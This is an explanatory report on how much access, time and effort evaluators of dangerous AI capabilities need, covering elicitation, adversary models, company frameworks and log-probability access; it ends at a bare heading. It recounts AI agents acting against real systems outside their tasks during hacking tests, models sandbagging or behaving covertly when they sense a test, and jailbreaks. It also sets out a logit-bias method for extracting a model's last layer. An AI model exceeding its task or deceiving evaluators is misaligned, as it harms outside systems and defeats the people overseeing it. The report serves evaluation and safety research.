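# How much access and effort to give evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities

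## Two ways a capability test can mislead

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many now also work as agents, running programs, using websites and carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

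Evaluators almost never test the harm itself, because it would be unethical to, for example, give an amateur a chatbot and see whether they make a bioweapon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes using proxy tasks instead, which evaluators believe closely track the dangerous ability. A proxy may be a multiple-choice test on laboratory methods, a set of open-ended questions that an expert grades, or a hacking exercise that the model attempts as an agent. It may also be an uplift trial, which compares people who attempt a difficult task with the model's help to people who have, say, only the internet. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out the steps behind most such tests: evaluators break a threat down into the abilities it requires, map which of these depend on which, choose tasks for them, and turn the results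 into a probability that the model can do each task.

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models. Independent organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, also test them, as do government bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute depends on companies' goodwill because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make them share a model. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, but has since reversed that decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

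A wrong test result in either direction can change who gets a model and with what safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks these safeguards and is available only to a small number of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the release, attributes the split to the model's powerful capabilities. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons and judges that it falls short of the threshold for novel ones, though this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, out of general release because of its jump in ability.

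### Elicitation and the strength of the evaluator

A model's capabilities lie in its weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its output. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training a finished model further on chosen examples or rewards. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers transform. It then gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities computed from these scores. Chatbot users normally see only the text.

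Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal can look like an inability. Evaluators therefore prefer to test a helpful-only model, a version without that training, when they can get one. For instance, when Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a political or commercial influence campaign, the fully trained version refused, so its results alone could not show whether the model could run one. The helpful-only version remained well below what an autonomous operation would need.

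Even a model that is not deliberately underperforming rarely shows its best performance when first tested. Elicitation means drawing out that performance through prompting, tools, more computation or training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test found and what more or better elicitation would have found, and it can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark of software flaws known as buffer overflows. The model exploited 5% of them in the original test. After another team built better software around it, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several.

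How much of the gap an evaluator closes depends on auditor strength, which combines access to the model, information about it, skill, computing power and time. Access ranges from black-box (queries only) through grey-box (some of the internals) to white-box (all of them). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an outside team with three weeks or less usually has no time to design new methods or re-run tests that failed, whatever access it has.

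A score therefore means little unless readers know how strong the evaluator was. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026) likewise argues that an academic paper's claim about a model's ability applies only to the configuration tested if the paper doesn't say how the researchers elicited that ability.

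Stronger tests can also be dangerous to run. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people and systems outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls, and was able to resume most of its work by October 2026.

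### Undershoot and overshoot

A test undershoots when it shows less ability than the relevant user or attacker could get from the model. The first GPT-4 Turbo result is an example, because anyone with the better software could have gotten the model to score far above 5%. Undershoot can also result from refusals, a shortage of time or skill, or sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true ability in a test.

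The opposite error, which gets less attention, is to overstate what a model can do. This happens when a test measures an ability that the evaluator supplied, or that almost any model would show under the same treatment. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on the answers to a set of dangerous questions and then asks it those questions, it will do well, but so would a model that nobody considers dangerous. Unlimited attempts have a similar effect when guessing can succeed and the evaluator counts only the best attempt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there is always some further way to improve a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no natural stopping point, and an evaluator who continues until the model succeeds has guaranteed the result.

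Charnock and colleagues use the related terms "false negative" for a dangerous capability that goes undetected and "false positive" for an overestimate. They expect more access and time to reduce both, since evaluators could re-run tests and would understand the model better. This seems right for errors that come from noise or a misread transcript. It does not hold for an ability that the evaluator's own training added to the model, because the ability will appear in every re-run. Evaluators need separate checks to tell whether training revealed an ability or taught it.

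### An example with invented numbers

Each of the two errors makes a different verdict less reliable, as simple arithmetic can show. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The true positive rate is the share of guilty systems that the audit flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent ones that it flags by mistake. Here a guilty system is a dangerous one, meaning that the relevant attacker could get the harmful ability out of the model.

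The likelihood ratio of a test result is the chance of getting that result from a dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from a harmless one. Multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is above or below 1, the more the odds change.

- Positive result: true positive rate ÷ false positive rate
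- Negative result: (1 − true positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

This example has three evaluators. The first is weak. The second is matched, meaning it has about the same skill, access and budget as the attacker in question. The third has unlimited fine-tuning, time and attempts. All the rates in the table are invented.

| Test (invented rates) | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Ratio, positive result | Ratio, negative result |
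|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Matched | 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 1 | none: it never comes out negative |

To see the effect of these ratios, suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so a model picked at random has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The weak test passes 932 models, 140 of them dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the chance from 20% to 15%, which barely justifies running the test. The matched test passes 740 models, only 20 of them dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance to 2.7%.

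Positive results, by contrast, become less reliable as the test gets stronger. The weak test flags 68 models, 60 of which are dangerous, so a flagged model has an 88% chance of being dangerous. For the matched test, the chance is 69%. The unlimited test flags all thousand models, so it catches every dangerous one, but a flagged model's chance of being dangerous is 20%, the same as before the test.

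So neither a negative result from a weak test nor a positive result from an over-strong one is much evidence. The weak test gives the most convincing positives of the three, because if a hurried evaluator with a chat window can elicit an ability, the model has it and it is easy to bring out. This depends on the invented 1%, though, since a weak test can also be carelessly built. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiple-choice benchmarks often let models reach the right answer by shortcuts, which inflates their scores. A weak test built like that would raise false alarms as well as miss real abilities.

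The unlimited evaluator's 100% is an extreme. A very strong but slightly less extreme test might flag 99.9% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones (these figures are also invented). Its positives are still almost no evidence of danger, with a ratio of about 1.05. Its negatives have a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 5, or 0.02, so a model that passes has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. When a very strong evaluator tries everything and still finds no dangerous capability, that is the best evidence of safety a test can give. But few models will ever pass such a test, including only 40 of the 800 harmless ones in the example.

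### What a failure is worth

Barnett and Thiergart draw a stricter distinction between passing and failing a test. They argue that completing a task conclusively shows that a model has the ability, so evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure is not strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. They therefore think evaluations cannot set an upper bound.

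The first half needs an amendment, because once the evaluator has trained the model, a success shows only what the model can do with that training. The second half may be too strict. A failure should lower the estimated odds of danger, possibly by a lot, depending on how reliably the test catches dangerous models. But nobody knows how reliably a real test does this. The matched evaluator's 90% was an assumption, and real evaluators have no set of models known to be dangerous on which to measure their own rate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests in general were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has since become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

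One response is to read every result as a lower bound and keep a conservative margin above it, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. *Safety Cases* (2024) applies this to the inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. The claim is easy to accept for GPT-2, an early, weak language model, since no plausible improvement in tools would make it dangerous. It is harder to accept for a model that only just fails, because somebody may publish the missing tool after release. The margin helps only while models stay well short of the threshold, and Anthropic's "much less clear judgment" suggests how quickly that distance can shrink.

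Much also depends on what people presume before the test begins. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject its starting assumption but can never significantly confirm it. If a model is presumed harmless, the evaluator has to show that it is dangerous. The developer then does best by giving as little access as possible, because an evaluator with too little access finds nothing and the presumption stands. If the model is presumed dangerous, the developer has a reason to give more access. Something like this second rule applied in 2025, when, as Bengio and colleagues record, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under that rule, though, overshoot becomes the more serious error, because a developer can never prove a model harmless to an evaluator of unlimited strength,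 however harmless the model is.

Barnett and Thiergart hold that a negative result can count as evidence about misuse by people if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. A helpful-only model or fine-tuning may give evaluators that advantage, as long as the attackers cannot get the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends an effort comparable to a motivated attacker's, says that doing more is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and leaves the right amount as an open question. The disagreement is about how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm and the labour of testing. Both positions measure the evaluator against an attacker rather than against the most that anyone could ever do with the model, so evaluators cannot work out how much effort is enough until someone specifies the attacker.

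## Deciding whose abilities the evaluator stands in for

The reference adversary is the person or group whose skill, access and budget the evaluator tries to match. Whoever commissions a test should name this adversary before discussing access, because a model that is little help to someone who can only chat with it may help someone who can retrain it a lot.

"Malicious actors" is too vague a description to test against. A useful one covers how the adversary reaches the model, what they can change about it, what they already know, and how much money and time they have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives two good examples. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, while its threshold for novel weapons concerns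 a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. Evaluators learn little about one group by testing for the other, because people with a basic background need help with steps that the PhDs could do unaided, and the PhDs would ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

Evaluators should often have different access from the adversary they stand in for. Someone who wants a hosted chatbot's help with a weapon can spend months looking for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, or can copy one that somebody else found. Evaluators rarely have that long. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a helpful-only model makes up for the missing time by treating the search for a jailbreak as already successful. The result shows what the model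 could do for a user who got past the safeguards, and somebody has to test separately how hard it is to get past them.

### Six adversaries

The table gives a suggested starting budget for each of six adversaries. Evaluators should adjust these budgets to the harm in question.

| Adversary | Access for the evaluator | Data | Computing power | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user of a hosted model | Queries to a helpful-only version, at the highest settings and with the tools customers get | Public documents, pasted into prompts | What a few paid accounts can buy | The background named in the threat, plus a good prompter | Weeks, repeated while the model is on sale |
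| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The same, plus the service itself, with its data screening on and then off | Thousands of public examples, some disguised to pass screening | The service's own limits | One engineer with fine-tuning experience | Several weeks |
| Downloader of open weights | Full weights and any kind of training | Anything public, other models' outputs, automatically graded practice tasks | A rented cluster, at the budget of the best-funded plausible group | Machine-learning engineers and experts in the harm | Months, plus a margin for later methods |
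| Thief of closed weights | Full weights, and the developer's code if a thief could take that too | The same, plus a state's or criminal group's private data | A state's or large criminal group's budget | A professional team | Months |
| Developer's own staff | Helpful-only and unfinished versions, internal tools, training code | Internal data | What an employee could use without approval | Expert | Weeks, before internal use begins |
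| The model itself | The model in its real internal setting, with its actual tools and permissions | Whatever it can read there | Whatever it can start on its own | No human help | The longest run the company allows |

For the ordinary user, the main question is which version of the product to test. OpenAI announced a model called Astra in 2026, and the hacking results it showed came from a special access programme called Daybreak Blue, not the default product (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Those scores are right for a vetted customer but too high for an ordinary user, unless that user gets past the safeguards. This is possible, because Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, so about one in twelve got past the model's own refusals, though other safeguards might still have stopped them.

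A fine-tuning customer can change a model's weights without having a copy of them. The provider can screen the training data and close the account, so the evaluator should try to get harmful data past the screening and also measure what happens without screening. A company that adds fine-tuning to an existing model needs a new test, because the old one was designed for a weaker adversary.

People who download a model's weights and people who steal them can both train the model however they like. Few groups could steal a leading company's weights, and those that could are probably skilled and well funded. Anyone can download open weights, and even people who couldn't retrain them can use a modified version, because one capable person can retrain the model and upload it for everyone else. Versions of open models with the refusals removed already circulate. The evaluator of an open model should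 therefore match the most capable person likely to share a modified version, who may be far more skilled than the typical downloader.

The number of people with access also matters for closed models. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat behind the standard required many people to have unguarded access, and that a jailbreak that works on nearly any request was more likely than theft to give them that access. This reasoning would fail for a harm that one well-equipped group could cause alone, and the thief would then matter more.

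Employees often have tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and some could modify the model without permission. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

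Evaluators need a different kind of test when the adversary is the model itself. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The agents responsible were taking a hacking test at the time. OpenAI later gave models the hardest tasks from that test and added decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These figures measure what a model tends to do. An evaluator can usually ignore that when the adversary is human, because the scenario already assumes, for example, a terrorist's bad intentions. When the model is the adversary, the evaluator has to examine its intentions as well as its abilities. Testing it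 with help from a skilled human prompter would also overstate what it could do alone.

These adversaries reach the model at different times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. A test in the last week before public release comes too late to guard against staff or the model itself, and possibly too late to guard against a thief, who can steal the weights as soon as they are worth taking.

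Most models face several of these adversaries. An evaluator who is short of time can start with the human adversary who has the most access and skill. If a well-run test finds no dangerous capability, weaker adversaries are unlikely to find one. If it does find one, the evaluator has to repeat the test with less access to learn who else could get the same result.

### What the developers' frameworks ask for

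Of the two leading American companies, OpenAI has the more explicit rules on elicitation. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators use the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. This is meant to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". The effort should depend on how much access OpenAI expects threat actors to have, so evaluators should fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. Releasing weights or enabling fine-tuning can also trigger a new evaluation of an existing model. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound and plans to reassess as techniques improve. It gives no figure for hours, people or computing power.

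This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still using its thresholds in September 2026, when it classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI is working on a replacement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it would extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that in late September the company was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards.

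Anthropic's policy gives more detail about adversaries and much less about effort. Its original 2023 version called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the requirement to match adversaries' efforts appears only in the history of changes. Anthropic now promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk.

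Anthropic dropped the numbers because specific methods go out of date. They do, but a number gives outsiders something to check. Anthropic (2026) records in its list of policy updates that its own review in 2024 found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Even so, an outsider could easily spot such an omission with a written minimum to compare against, but would struggle to with only a promise of significant effort.

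Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical safety, discussed above, recommends that evaluators put in effort comparable to a motivated attacker's. The first version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, relied on early-warning tests designed to trigger before a model reached a dangerous level. The company aimed to repeat them whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Triggering early leaves a margin for the model to improve between tests. That margin doesn't cover an attacker who is better at elicitation than the evaluator, which needs a separate margin.

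An evaluator still has to decide when to stop. METR's elicitation guidelines provide one of the few public yardsticks, describing an effort that an experienced small team could hopefully manage within a month. That is a reasonable match for what a determined user of a hosted model could do, but well short of what a state could do with stolen weights.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it had deliberately made worse at hacking. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skill but removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared to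 90.5% for a version trained with that data. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

The filtering modestly lowered the model's score on the test, from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the filtering undid about a sixth of the improvement.

The 81% is a fair estimate for someone who uses the model as Moonshot built it, but not necessarily for someone who downloads it and restores the knowledge Moonshot removed. Descriptions of software flaws, working exploits and the patches that fix them are widely available. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked. Restoring some of the knowledge may not require training. The model can take in a million tokens at once, so a user could give it the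 relevant manuals and past exploits. An evaluator with query access could test the effect of supplying these documents, but not the effect of retraining.

Filtering should still be harder to undo than refusals. A model that has learned to refuse still has the ability in its weights, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to expose it. If the training data never contained the material, whoever downloads the model has to teach it the ability. That could cost very little, given how good the model already is at coding, or almost as much as Moonshot saved by leaving the material out. We can't tell which from the two scores. The 90.5% isn't a ceiling either, since an attacker could train the model on hacking alone and end up above the unfiltered version.

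The model's size is some protection. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts it in the class of 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The weights of its predecessor, Kimi K3, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast, so even running such a model requires a server with many high-end chips, and retraining it takes more. This rules out most individuals, but not a funded group or a company, and anyone who could afford to run the model could use a copy that one group had retrained.

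No published test appears to have fine-tuned K3.1 Pro to see how much of its hacking ability comes back. The nearest evidence is a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the best American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser but set a new high among open-weight models. K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing, so an attacker had no refusals to remove, but the evaluation can't show how filtering affected its successor, K3.1 Pro.

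A direct test would be to fine-tune K3.1 Pro on public hacking material at several budgets and record the score at each. If a few thousand dollars brought the score back to 90%, the filtering would have added very little safety. If it took millions, most attackers could not afford to restore the lost ability. Moonshot is well placed to run this test because it already has the unfiltered version for comparison. OpenAI set a precedent when it fine-tuned its own open-weight model for harmful uses before releasing it in 2025.

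Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. If that limit includes closed American models, K3.1 Pro may well stay within it. The model seems less likely to stay within the previous limit for open weights, because K3 had just set a new high and the filtered K3.1 Pro beats its predecessor on Moonshot's own test.

### Worst case or realistic case

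Evaluators who agree on who the adversary is can still disagree about how capable to assume it is. Some want to test for the worst case, with the best team and the largest budget anyone might bring, while others want to test for what attackers will probably do.

The best argument for assuming the worst case is that attackers need to succeed only once and can then share what worked. An evaluation team works for a few weeks and tries the methods it knows. Thousands of users may work on the same model for years, and everyone else can download or copy what the most successful of them produces. An estimate of the typical attacker's ability is therefore irrelevant. The evaluator also doesn't know what real attackers can do, and the people with the most dangerous skills have good reasons to hide them.

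The best argument for the realistic case is that a test should measure what the model adds. A group that can assemble expert engineers, a large cluster and specialised hacking data may not need this particular model, because it could use those resources on another model or attack without one. OpenAI and Anthropic both include a similar comparison in their thresholds. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A test that gives the adversary every resource measures what those resources contribute, and it can delay useful models without improving safety. Moonshot makes a related point about defence, arguing that open weights let more organisations check their own software for flaws.

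Assuming a realistic adversary is easier to justify for hosted models. If the evaluator underestimates users, the developer can notice the misuse, test again and restrict access, so OpenAI's promise to reassess as techniques improve is useful for these models. With published weights, reassessment can only reveal that the earlier decision was wrong. Underestimating users then does far more harm than overestimating them, and it makes sense to assume an adversary near the top of the plausible range. Evaluators should still compare the model with others already available, because a new release adds little danger if the same fine-tuning makes an older open model just as dangerous.

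Attackers will also be able to use methods on published weights that nobody has invented yet. The GPT-4 Turbo example above shows how much better software alone can add to a model's abilities. K3.1 Pro's weights will stay the same while scaffolds, training methods and public data improve, so a test in 2026 can't include the methods an attacker will have in 2028. The usual answer is a safety margin, but nobody knows how large to make it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it couldn't use its techniques to confidently predict the buffer its own policy required. Developers could get a rough estimate by retesting old open models each year with current methods and measuring how quickly the scores rise.

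Time can also make a model less dangerous, because newer models overtake it and defenders improve. How much this helps depends on the harm. Software companies can patch the flaws that a 2026 model knows how to exploit, so its knowledge of particular attacks becomes less useful. A recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous until somebody develops and distributes a vaccine or treatment, so the margin should be larger for biology than for hacking.

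## What each level of access lets an evaluator do

To test what an adversary could do with a model, an evaluator needs the same access as the adversary or a substitute for it, which usually only the developer can grant. Access ranges from querying the model to having a full copy of its weights, and the developer can share documents about the model at any level. More access mainly makes the evaluator less likely to underestimate what the model can do. It also gives the evaluator more ways to add an ability the model didn't already have, and exposes the developer to more harm if the evaluator is careless or dishonest.

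### Queries to the released product

Anyone can query a released model through its app or its API, the interface that lets other software send it prompts. This gives evaluators no access that the public lacks, and it lets them test the product customers use, with its safeguards running. Overshoot is rarely a problem, since other customers can probably repeat whatever an evaluator gets the model to do.

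A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may not know the answer, it may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the prompt or the reply. These filters are usually separate models called classifiers, and Casper and colleagues note that an evaluator who can only send queries can't study them apart from the model they protect. Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits can keep the number of attempts too low for a statistically significant result. The developer may also change the product during testing, and then nobody can repeat the test on the same model.

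Queries also leave most of a model's behaviour unexplored, because evaluators can't try every possible prompt and have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues consider this unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

### Safeguards off and reasoning visible

Before release, a developer can give evaluators much more access while still limiting them to sending and reading text, with no view of the model's internals. It can switch off the filters, supply a helpful-only version, show the model's full reasoning and share checkpoints (copies of the model saved at various points in training).

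Switching safeguards off one at a time shows which of them caused a failure. Suppose the product gives no useful answer to a virology question, even with its filters off, but the helpful-only version of the model answers it. Then the model has the knowledge, and its refusal training kept it from answering. If the helpful-only version fails too, the evaluator can mostly rule out refusal and look for a bad prompt, a missing tool or a lack of knowledge.

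Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and products often show customers only a summary. The full text helps an evaluator see whether the model misread the task, gave up early, decided not to help or lacked one fact, each of which needs a different fix. The text is an incomplete record, because a model's stated reasons often differ from what produced its answer.

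Evaluators learn more if they can edit a model's reasoning as well as read it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3, whose reasoning sometimes included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. When the experimenters removed those remarks, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who could only read the reasoning would have seen the remarks without learning how much they affected the model's behaviour.

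Checkpoints let an evaluator follow an ability through training. If a model's hacking score falls suddenly after safety training, for example, the model may still have the ability but have learned not to show it. Checkpoints also let outside teams start testing before the final model exists, though their results may not apply to the final model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the 20 working days before release.

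The main risk at this level is misuse. A dishonest evaluator can use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack as easily as an honest one can use it to test for that ability. Raw reasoning is also commercially valuable because a competitor could train its own model on it.

### Log-probabilities and logits

An evaluator who can only read answers has to estimate how likely an answer is by sampling it many times. This works badly for rare answers. Suppose a question has one fixed correct answer, such as the name of a compound, and the model gives it once in 10,000 samples on average. With *p* as the chance per sample and *n* as the number of samples:

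- Chance of seeing the answer at least once: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ
- With 1,000 samples: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%
- Samples needed for a 95% chance: ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999, or about 30,000

If a model answers a question correctly about once in 10,000 samples, an evaluator who takes 1,000 samples will usually see no correct answers and may report that the model lacks the knowledge. Even 30,000 samples will typically produce only about three correct answers, which gives a very rough estimate of the rate. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the true rate takes about 100 correct answers, and so about a million samples.

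An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can calculate the probability of the correct answer directly. Suppose the answer is four tokens long, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, each calculated given the correct tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.0001. In logarithms, the evaluator adds −1.61, −3.00, −2.30 and −2.30 to get −9.21, the natural logarithm of 0.0001. This takes a single query if the API can score text that the evaluator supplies.

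Many APIs return log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates and a few of the most likely alternatives at each position. If the correct token is the fiftieth most likely and the API lists twenty, the evaluator learns only that its probability is low.

Log-probabilities remove the sampling error, but someone still has to decide whether it matters that a model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts. It matters little if the user can't tell that answer from the 9,999 others, but it could matter a lot if the user can check answers automatically, as hackers often can, because 30,000 attempts may take few resources.

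This method works for a fixed answer because there is only one string to score. In an open-ended task, such as writing an exploit for a software flaw, many different strings would work, and the model's chance of success is their total probability. The model might assign a tiny probability to the evaluator's reference solution and still nearly always succeed with a different one. With an agent, the result also depends on what the computer sends back at each step, which token scores don't include.

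Models that reason before answering are an intermediate case, because the answer's probability depends on the reasoning. The evaluator can sample, for example, 50 chains of reasoning and average the probability of the correct answer after each one. This is usually more precise than counting correct answers in 50 samples, but it still misses successful reasoning that is too rare to appear in the sample. Charnock and colleagues suggest that log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test period, because evaluators need fewer samples.

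Evaluators without access to log-probabilities can still estimate the probabilities of common outputs by sampling. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that up to 16 samples per text were enough to rank texts roughly by their probability under the open model OLMo-7B. But 16 samples have only a 0.16% chance of including an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries.

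### What log-probabilities reveal about a model

Outsiders can also use these scores to work out parts of a model's design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them to find the width of several OpenAI models, meaning how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each token. Width often correlates with total size, which companies usually keep secret.

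The attack relies on the shape of the model's last layer. This layer takes a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width, and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while *h* is typically a few thousand, so every list of 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same *h* patterns. Once an attacker has collected the logits for more than *h* prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is the width. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, which is the model's true width. The same data also give the last layer's matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

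OpenAI's API returned only the top five log-probabilities, but its logit bias feature let customers add a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens. Researchers used this feature to push four tokens at a time into the top five, then subtracted the bias and compared the results with the token that was originally most likely. By repeating this, they recovered the relative logits for the whole vocabulary. For under $20, they extracted the full last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths and asked the researchers not to publish them.

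OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper with both log-probabilities and logit bias, so one defence is to forbid using them together. Logit bias alone is still enough if the attacker pays for more queries. Adding random noise to the scores doesn't fully stop the attack either. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) tried this on a toy model with a width of 64 and could still read off the width when the noise was as large as the logits, though the noise made the recovered matrix less accurate.

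Researchers have kept finding smaller leaks. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 log-probabilities from a single query to identify a model's number format. They found that OpenAI had moved from a 32-bit format in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a 16-bit one in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) described a way to recover logits from the rounding that happens when an API adds a customer's bias to them.

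Public access to log-probabilities has become patchy. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a check of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 returned log-probabilities, mostly for no more than 20 tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers quote an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Some could still get them from the GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 models by switching reasoning off, but requests for several alternative tokens often failed. Outside evaluators now usually have to make a special request for this access.

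Giving a vetted evaluator token scores seems to add little security risk. To find that a model has a width of 2,048, an attacker needs the scores of more than 2,048 tokens for each of more than 2,048 prompts, or over four million scores. A test with 1,000 questions and ten-token answers needs 10,000. A developer could therefore cap the number of scores well below what the attack needs without interfering with the test.

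The leak also seems limited to the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. Khilar argues that the limit is inherent. In a toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in a matrix below the last layer could change without altering any output, so nobody could work out their values from outputs alone.

### Input embeddings

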